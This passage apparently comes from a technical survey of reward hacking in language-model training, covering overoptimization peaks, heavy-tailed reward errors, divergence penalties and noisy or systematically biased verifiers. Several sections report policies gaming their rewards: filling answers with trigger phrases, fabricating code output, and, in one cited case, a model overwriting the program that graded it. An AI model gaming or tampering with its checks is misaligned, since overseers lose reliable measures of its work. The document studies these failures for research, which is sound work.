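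*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states the theorem cited earlier, that V_G has at most one turning point, for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If the example includes a fourth output with a starting probability of 10⁻⁸, a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 3, V_G peaks as before, falls to about −0.88 at 1/β = 8 and rises again to 0.94 at 1/β = 15. V_G does have at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases.

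The covariance depends on r_G, so developers can't compute it from the proxy alone. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate where the peak lies. The true scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to use throughout training.

### Measured peaks

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward and labeled the comparisons for training smaller proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy, either with PPO or by picking the best of n sampled answers. With d = √KL, the true reward followed

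- d(a − c·d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − c·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and c are fitted constants. The curves peak at d = a/(2c) and d = exp(a/c − 1). The best-of-n formula passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For small 1/β, the closed form gives a gain in V_P of about Var(r_P)/β and a KL divergence of about Var(r_P)/(2β²). The gain is therefore about √(2 Var(r_P) KL), which is why it starts out proportional to √KL. V_G initially rises in proportion to the gain in V_P.

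In the PPO runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The true reward levelled off sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the hyperparameters.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the peak in true reward. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

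In 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reported peaks in true reward for proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. The experiments used 12,600 sampled answers for each of 800 prompts. If a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best choice was to keep the reference policy unchanged.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. The true reward was a 70-billion-parameter model, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used best-of-n and also reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by exp(r_P/β), which approximates the closed-form optimum. In both cases the peak grew roughly as √log M, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M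 fit almost as well.

Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K passes about log(pM), a larger KL budget can't increase the true reward. But the theory doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak. The proxy in the proofs is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and for such a proxy V_G equals V_P on average, so optimizing it harder would make the true reward level off. The decline in real runs must come from reward models that use their data less well than this proxy does.

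*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows accuracy declining in an actual GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

The KL divergence in the training log was about 0.007 at step 45. If this were the divergence between distributions of complete answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the early drop in accuracy to about 8 points. The log therefore probably shows a per-token average, although chance may explain part of the drop. KL budgets from different papers are comparable only if the papers measure KL in the same way.

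Real training also doesn't reach the closed-form optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit everywhere, but PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive hyperparameter search.

The path of training can matter even when the optimum is the same. Suppose developers train with penalty β until convergence, make the result the new reference policy and train again with the same β. The second optimum is proportional to π₀ exp(2r_P/β), which is also the optimum for penalty β/2 with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared repeated resets with a schedule that lowers β to β/i in round i. The schedule did better than a fixed β, and the resets did better than both.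 The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it reached in the previous round.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The closed-form optimum exists only if Z_P is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, Z_P is infinite for every β.

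Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high V_P and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π₀. The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t and leaves everything else in proportion. This raises the average reward by at least about c. If F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) log(c/(tF(t))).

For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. With F(t) = t⁻³ and c = 10, only one answer in a thousand needs a reward above t when t = 10,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. When t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay close to 10 for large t.

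A policy this close to π₀ can't have a much higher true reward if r_G is light-tailed. V_P therefore goes to infinity while V_G ends up no higher than it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, and it also holds for models that generate text one token at a time.

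The result for light tails is much better. If Δ and r_G are independent and light-tailed and r_G has no upper limit, V_G at the optimum goes to infinity as β goes to zero. (The tails must be lighter than exponential, or the optimum stops existing at some positive β.) The covariance rule explains why. The factor exp((r_G + Δ)/β) splits into a part for r_G and a part for Δ, so r_G and Δ remain independent at every β. The covariance of r_G and r_P is then the variance of r_G, which is never negative.

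Independence therefore rules out a peak. The three-output example lacks independence because its only overrated output is also the worst one. Errors that average to zero at every level of true reward aren't enough to rule out a peak. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true reward r_G and an error that is zero except where r_G lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre answers. If we select for ever higher proxy rewards, the average true reward does not exceed 1 in the limit, although some answers are far better.

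Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama texts, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

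In a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly, the best one had a reward of 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340), so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

These tests provide some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but they can't rule it out. They measure the tail of the proxy reward, not of its error, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a length limit has only finitely many possible answers, so no reward is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether the reward behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the range that training can reach.

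The peak that Gao and colleagues found needs explaining if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that error and true reward were dependent, because policies optimized toward large errors may activate features that people dislike. They also suggest that better searches might reveal heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but bounding can introduce an error. If developers clip a stock-trading agent's profits, for example, the agent has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

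### Other penalties

The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖π₀) = C(π) − 1, penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than KL. In the example with F(t) = t⁻³ and t = 10,000, the KL divergence is 0.02, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, V_P can't exceed its value under π₀ by more than √χ² times the standard deviation of r_P. A small chi-squared divergence therefore rules out a large gain in V_P for any reward with finite variance, even if it is heavy-tailed.

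Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the optimum for a family of constraints based on Rényi divergences, which includes KL as a limiting case. For the member that corresponds to chi-squared, it is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · max(r_P(y) − t, 0),

where the threshold t depends on how strict the constraint is. A high score now increases an answer's probability linearly instead of exponentially. In the three-output example, t = 0 gives the good output a probability of 98% and the bad one 2%. V_G is then 0.96, nearly twice the best value under a KL penalty. But if the constraint is loose enough, the policy still moves to the bad output.

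Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Since ordinary proxy rewards looked light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10, which keeps the ranking of the answers the same. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while Rényi penalties of higher order gave a smoother and steadier relationship between the proxy reward and that score. However, they kept the penalty weight fixed at 1. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a higher order was also a stronger penalty, which may explain part of the benefit.

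Penalties such as the chi-squared divergence also discourage rare good answers. Moving all probability to an answer that π₀ gives once in a million samples has a KL divergence of 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. This is a serious drawback if the purpose of training is to make rare correct solutions common. The threshold also removes good answers that the proxy scores too low. A chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate from samples when a few huge probability ratios dominate the average.

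For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend that the penalty compare occupancy measures instead of the usual action probabilities in each state. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance per step of making an irreversible mistake, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.036 per step, but the chance of a mistake within 100 steps rises from 1% to 63%. In their traffic simulation, human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so penalizing differences in occupancy directly discourages the policy that blocks the ramps.

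An occupancy penalty is harder to compute, because developers have to estimate visit frequencies from whole trajectories. Kwa and colleagues point out that it also doesn't fix the problem with heavy tails if it still uses KL. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the gain in V_G, given earlier, uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, which supports both penalizing occupancy and replacing KL with chi-squared.

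*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not make the proxy more accurate. The same is true of the other penalties. The paper also cites large-scale reasoning runs that omit the KL penalty on the grounds that a policy may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The ε²/(2β) bound does not cover these runs, so only the results for unpenalized training apply.

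## Random and systematic reward errors in language model training

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that it accepts, FNR the share of right answers that it rejects, and TPR = 1 − FNR the share of right answers that it accepts. Youden's index is

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

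How well J predicts training depends on whether the reward errors are random or systematic. An error is random if its probability depends only on the true reward, and systematic if it also depends on other properties of the prompt or answer, such as the answer's format or a keyword in it.

### Random errors multiply the gradient by J

Let the true reward be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the verifier's errors are random, its average reward is TPR for every right answer and FPR for every wrong one, so

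E[r_P | y] = FPR + J · r_G(y).

The constant FPR drops out of the policy gradient, so

∇V_P = J∇V_G,  b = (J − 1)∇V_G.

This bias is purely relative, with ζ = 0 and m = (1 − J)². Since J can't exceed 1, m is below 1 exactly when J is positive. Ajalloeian and Stich prove that when m < 1, a relative bias only slows the descent.

The derivation goes further than their theorem and shows that when J is positive, gradient flow on the proxy follows the same path as gradient flow on the true reward, at J times the speed. When J is zero, the average gradient is zero and the policy only drifts with sampling noise. When J is negative, the policy follows the path backwards and unlearns the task. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the same scaling for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

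The noise doesn't shrink with the gradient, so a run needs on the order of 1/J² times as many answers to estimate the gradient's direction equally well. For J = 0.2, that is about 25 times as many.

The scaling also holds only if the verifier's error rates are the same on every prompt. Suppose that, for one shared parameter, the true gradient is 2 on geometry problems and −1 on algebra problems, so their sum pushes the parameter up. If J is 0.2 for geometry and 0.9 for algebra, the proxy gradients are 0.4 and −0.9, and their sum pushes the parameter down. So a verifier with a positive J on every prompt can still move shared parameters in the wrong direction.

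With a KL penalty, J affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Maximizing J·V_G − β KL is the same as maximizing V_G − (β/J) KL, so random errors act like a heavier penalty. With β = 0.1 and J = 0.5, a model that starts at 1% accuracy reaches only 60% at the optimum, compared with 99.6% with a perfect verifier, and longer training can't make up the difference. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty also settles at a lower accuracy when the verifier makes random errors.

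### What GRPO's normalization changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy's accuracy is a, the verifier passes a share q = FPR + J·a of the policy's answers, and the rewards have standard deviation σ_P = √(q(1 − q)) instead of σ_G = √(a(1 − a)). According to El Mansouri and colleagues, the gradient is then multiplied by J·σ_G/σ_P instead of J.

The sign still matches that of J, but the speed now depends on the type of error. Take a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time and a verifier with J = 0.6. The factor is 0.77 if all the verifier's errors are false negatives and 0.12 if all are false positives. False negatives make the rare rewards rarer, which lowers the standard deviation, so dividing by it restores part of the lost signal. False positives add many random rewards, which raises the standard deviation, so dividing by it weakens the signal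 further.

With a perfect verifier, GRPO makes no update on a problem that the policy never solves. If the verifier instead accepts 20% of wrong answers, then 83% of groups of eight contain both accepted and rejected answers, and each of these groups moves the parameters in a random direction. These updates average to zero but add noise.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the share of wrong answers, w. They group a model's answers to a prompt into recurring "reasoning modes", treat each mode as one output of a tabular policy, and average over the sampling. With one right and one wrong mode and step size α,

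dw/dt = −α(J/σ_P)w²(1 − w)².

One factor w(1 − w) comes from the policy gradient, and the other converts a change in the logit into a change in probability.

With more modes, the right-hand side is multiplied by a factor of at most 2 that depends on how concentrated the correct and incorrect answers are. When J is positive, the most likely correct mode gains probability at the expense of the other correct modes, while the incorrect modes become more equally likely as they disappear. So even a perfect verifier makes the policy's correct answers less diverse.

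In the late stage of training with a positive J, the share of wrong answers falls as

- √(FNR·TPR)/(αJt) if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers,
- 4/(α²Jt²) if it never does.

In the second case, the rewards become nearly identical as wrong answers disappear, so σ_P becomes small and dividing by it magnifies the shrinking gradient. Random rejections prevent this by keeping σ_P larger.

Rad and colleagues summarize the effect of noise as "rate, not fate" and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. But their equation implies that training speed can differ a lot between verifiers with the same J. The table shows the training times the equation gives for α = 1.

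| Verifier | From 99% to 50% wrong | From 50% to 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 20 |
| J = 0.7, 30% false positives | 72 | 24 |
| J = 0.7, 20% false positives and 10% false negatives | 65 | 52 |
| J = 0.7, 30% false negatives | 24 | 72 |

If the speed depended only on J, every entry for J = 0.7 would be 28. Most of the delay from false positives occurs while the policy is usually wrong, and most of the delay from false negatives occurs while it is usually right. At an accuracy of exactly 50%, swapping the false positive and false negative rates does not change the speed.

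### Random flips in code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty. They ran unit tests on each program, then randomly flipped the pass/fail result with chosen probabilities. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 steps.

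| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive, barely moved when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The experiment doesn't establish that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, because training stopped after two passes through the data, while accuracy was still rising.

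At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their late-stage rates in support, but those rates favor the verifier that makes only false positives. The early stage is a better explanation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the ratio J/σ_P is 2.3 times as large for the verifier that makes only false negatives, so that run should learn faster at first. (This treats all problems as equally hard, which they surely aren't.)

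The collapse at J = −0.1 was stronger than expected from the equation. At the start, the push away from right answers should have been three to eight times weaker than the push towards them at J = 0.3. Yet the model lost 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and gained at most 3.2 at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit and automatically get zero reward, which adds systematic false negatives and lowers J further. The model also has less room to improve than to get worse, since training can't raise accuracy on problems it never solves.

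*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers more combinations of error rates on a coding task, with both rates between 5% and 50%. The best unit-test reward in each run was between 0.86 and 0.91 whenever J was at least 0.3. It fell to 0.82 and 0.84 for the two combinations with J = 0.1, and to 0.78 at J = 0. The policy may have learned from a formatting penalty even when the verdicts carried no information.

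Runs with more false negatives than false positives did better than runs with the two error rates swapped in six of ten pairs and worse in three. Nearly every combination was run with only one random seed, so these differences mean little, and the paper concludes that they do not show either kind of error to be generally preferable.

### Results that do not fit

If random errors only rescale the gradient, they should cause similar delays in models trained with the same verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts at random while training several small models with Dr. GRPO on the MATH benchmark. With J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points of final accuracy and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The fixed run length and KL penalty explain why noise could lower final accuracy, but not why Qwen3-4B lost over a hundred times as much as Llama-3.2-3B. The lack of ratio clipping may have increased the losses.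 Gupta and Joshi note that these runs omitted it and that, in a short test, adding it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

The theory also failed to predict the results for a Llama model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems using PPO without a KL penalty. They inverted the rewards of all four sampled answers for a random share of questions. With rewards inverted on 40% of questions, J averages 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where J = 0, training failed, as predicted. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero at 30%, where J = 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

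Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning. Inverting rewards by question may also have contributed. When a policy gets all four answers to an inverted question wrong, all four earn a reward of 1. GRPO would make no update from these equal rewards, but PPO's learned baseline can't reflect which questions are inverted, so a weak policy gets many large updates unrelated to correctness. These updates cancel on average, but they might still make a finite training run fail.

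Qwen's success doesn't clearly support the theory either. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "first, I need to", regardless of whether its answers were correct. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the average policy gradient was zero. One proposed explanation is that clipping adds its own bias, which amplifies behaviors the model already has. Another is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, this model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%.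 *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 don't transfer to Llama or OLMo. This weakens the evidence as a whole, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

The opposite failure occurs when the answer key is wrong. If every reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects all right answers, so J can't be positive and right answers should never become more likely. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on such labels after removing correct ones that earlier "100% noisy" datasets had included by mistake. On math benchmarks, it did 8–10% worse than a model trained on clean labels, a substantial drop but far from a collapse. The wrong labels were a model's own wrong answers, so the reward may still have favored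 a readable format and sensible steps that end in a common mistake.

### The same J with a different end

When errors are systematic, J can completely fail to predict the outcome of training, even with exact gradients. Suppose a tabular policy gives the right answer with probability 20%, a wrong answer containing a keyword with probability 30%, and a wrong answer without it with probability 50%. The verifier accepts every right answer and every answer containing the keyword. It therefore accepts 30 of every 80 wrong answers, so FPR = 37.5% and J = 0.625.

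If errors at these rates were random, the policy would converge to the right answer. Here the right answer and the keyword answer both earn a reward of 1, and each one's logit rises in proportion to its probability. The keyword answer starts out more likely, so its lead grows until it has all the probability. Accuracy first rises from 20% to 28%, as both answers gain probability from the third, and then falls towards zero. The false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero.

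If the right answer starts at 30% and the keyword answer at 20%, the policy converges to the right answer. In this case J starts at 0.71, hardly different from 0.625. Dividing by σ_P, as GRPO does, changes how fast the policy moves along its path but not where it ends up.

Systematic and random errors with the same J can differ in the size of the bias b. At the start of the first example, ‖b‖² is 1.8 times ‖∇V_G‖², whereas random errors with the same J would make it only 0.14 times ‖∇V_G‖². The systematic bias also isn't parallel to the true gradient, which is why V_G can rise for a while before it falls. But computing ‖b‖ requires the true reward.

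### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could track the true reward and the verifier's error rates throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a method closely related to GRPO. Each step used 256 answers, four per question, and no question came up twice.

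The table shows pass@1, the share of new questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Clean | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a LaTeX display formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
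| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, the true reward lags behind clean training but ends up close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stays well below the clean result. In a collapse, it eventually falls.

Random errors caused delays, as predicted, though OLMo hadn't caught up after 500 steps. A random FNR of 50% hurt its performance more than twice as much as a random FPR of 50%, despite the same J. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' equation, in which false negatives do most of their harm when accuracy is high. Qwen showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

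When any answer containing "Certainly" earned a reward of 1, the models learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once every answer contains it, all answers earn the same reward and learning stops. The model may not have gained much by then. Lowering the sampling temperature alone, which concentrates a policy on its most likely tokens, raises the untrained Qwen's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. But the model could still solve 90% of the questions in 16 attempts, about as many as after clean training.

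When the keyword was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and made up its output because they had no interpreter to run it. This habit may have spread so easily because the reward favored it on every question, whereas the right answer differs from question to question. In 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4% of the questions.

The average error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. In the clearest case, one verifier accepts approximate answers on both sides of the right number, and another accepts them on only one side. The one-sided verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes, yet training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. A policy that is unsure of the result does best under the two-sided verifier by aiming for the exact number, but under the one-sided verifier it does better by aiming toward the side it accepts.

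The error rate is just as poor a predictor of how systematic false negatives affect learning. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Its FNR was close to 100% at first, so J was close to zero, and random errors at that rate would have nearly stopped learning. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the task. OLMo filled its answers with repeated words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Learning was delayed longer than with the formula rule, but accuracy improved in both cases.

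The regret bound for learned rewards explains why underrating an answer is a mild error. Underrating adds no regret in the limit if another equally good answer gets its full reward. But the policy learns nothing in a domain where the verifier rejects every correct answer.

### Which triggers a policy learns

Egashira and colleagues call the feature that sets off an error its trigger. To find out why some triggers lead to collapse, they defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, under the true reward, of the answers that contain it. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same questions. They then trained OLMo separately with each of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger for false positives. Before this training, the model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its answers. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

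| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

If a phrase occurs mostly in right answers, it becomes more common as they do, even if it starts out rare. Once the phrase is in every answer, the policy earns full reward whatever it calculates, and accuracy stops improving.

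If a phrase occurs mostly in wrong answers, rewards for right answers make it rarer and false positives make it more common, as in the keyword example. "Let me verify" was rare enough that it disappeared. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating its instructions, which contain the phrase, instead of solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and the results for the four phrases don't fit a product. In order of increasing product, the phrases end with accuracies of 2%, 89%, 72% and 68%.

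A trigger that ruins training for one policy can be harmless for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so the verifier made no mistakes on its answers and the run looked like clean training. Auditing the verifier on another model's answers would not have revealed this.

Optimization theory correctly predicts what happens when a trigger works only some of the time. If the verifier accepts wrong answers containing the keyword 80% of the time, those answers earn an average reward of 0.8, while right answers earn 1. Right answers therefore still maximize the proxy reward, though a policy may stall on the keyword first, as it can on any output with a middling reward that starts out likely. In the "python" runs with an 80% chance of acceptance, learning was slow but neither model fully collapsed. Qwen's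 reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. With a 50% chance, training went almost as well as with the clean verifier.

These results held across three random seeds and were similar with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers by hand, and the task is simple arithmetic.

### Errors in natural verifiers

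Gupta and Joshi's survey describes several cases in which a policy found a weakness that nobody had planted. One language-model judge tended to approve phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning, and during training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty answers. When Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

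Natural false positives don't always become more common during training. Incomplete unit tests for a set of short Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the rate of false positives didn't rise over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi count these false positives among the errors that a policy can't exploit.

One study compared training on a rule-based math checker with naturally occurring false negatives to training on a repaired version. The unrepaired checker slowed early learning and led to lower final accuracy (51.8% compared with 54.5%). This result is consistent with a harmless delay only if longer training would have closed the gap.

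Judges can also make a policy worse when J is well above zero. In one experiment, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy gives J = 0.62, which would be enough for steady learning if the errors were random.

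Real errors are often not random in this sense. When a rule-based checker scored eight answers to the same question, its failures had a correlation of 0.53, although some questions may be harder to check than others. Error rates also depend on which model writes the answers. A verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That measurement compared different models, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that directly measured whether audits on fixed answers underestimate how many exploitable false positives a policy produces during training. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of a run.

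## Which corrections move the limit

After a long run with a biased gradient, the remaining error comes partly from noise and partly from bias, and most routine adjustments to training reduce only the part from noise. For the example with the 5 misrecorded as a 7, the table gives the expected loss above the true minimum for runs that start at θ = 0.

| Run | Step size | Samples per step | Steps | Excess from noise | Excess from bias |
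|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Smaller steps | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Larger batches | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Longer run | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Smaller steps, and the 7 becomes a 6 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Only the last run changes the data. Halving the recording error halves the bias and cuts its contribution to the loss to a quarter.

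In language-model training, sampling more answers per prompt acts like a larger batch. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school math (the GSM8K dataset) using a verifier with injected errors. Even with many more answers per prompt, the models remained less accurate than models trained without those errors. A KL penalty or a fixed number of updates could explain this, because extra samples change neither.

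### Correcting for known error rates

With random errors, a verifier's average reward for an answer is FPR + J·r_G. Solving for r_G gives a corrected reward,

r̂ = (r_P − FPR)/J,

whose average is exactly the true reward. Suppose FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0.3, so J = 0.5. A pass now earns 1.6 and a fail −0.4. A right answer passes 70% of the time and earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, while a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

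El Mansouri and colleagues build this correction into Dr. GRPO and GRPO. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes the FPR term, so the correction only multiplies the reward gradient by 1/J. Without a KL penalty, this changes the speed of training but not the limit. With a penalty, it moves the limit to what it would be with a perfect verifier. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and J = 0.5, this raises the limiting accuracy from 60% to 99.6%. Lowering β to 0.05 instead would have the same effect.

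The correction can do more if the error rates vary and developers know them for each kind of prompt. In the earlier example with geometry and algebra problems, dividing each proxy gradient by its own J restores the true gradients, 2 and −1. Using a single pair of global rates, as El Mansouri and colleagues do in their experiments, would leave the sum of the gradients with the wrong sign.

GRPO needs an extra step because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This cancels any rescaling, so r̂ and r_P produce the same update. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards, by subtracting the variance that the flips add, and divide by that estimate instead.

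Someone also has to measure the error rates. To get J within a relative error δ with probability 1 − h, it is enough to check

2 log(4/h) / (δ²J²)

right answers and as many wrong ones. For J = 0.5, a 10% error and 95% confidence, that is about 3,500 of each. For J = 0.1 it is about 88,000. El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 of each for GSM8K and made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may fool a reward model more often than these do.

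The table shows final accuracy with Dr. GRPO when the reward came from real reward models whose scores were converted to pass or fail. The last two rows are for APPS, a set of coding problems.

| Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
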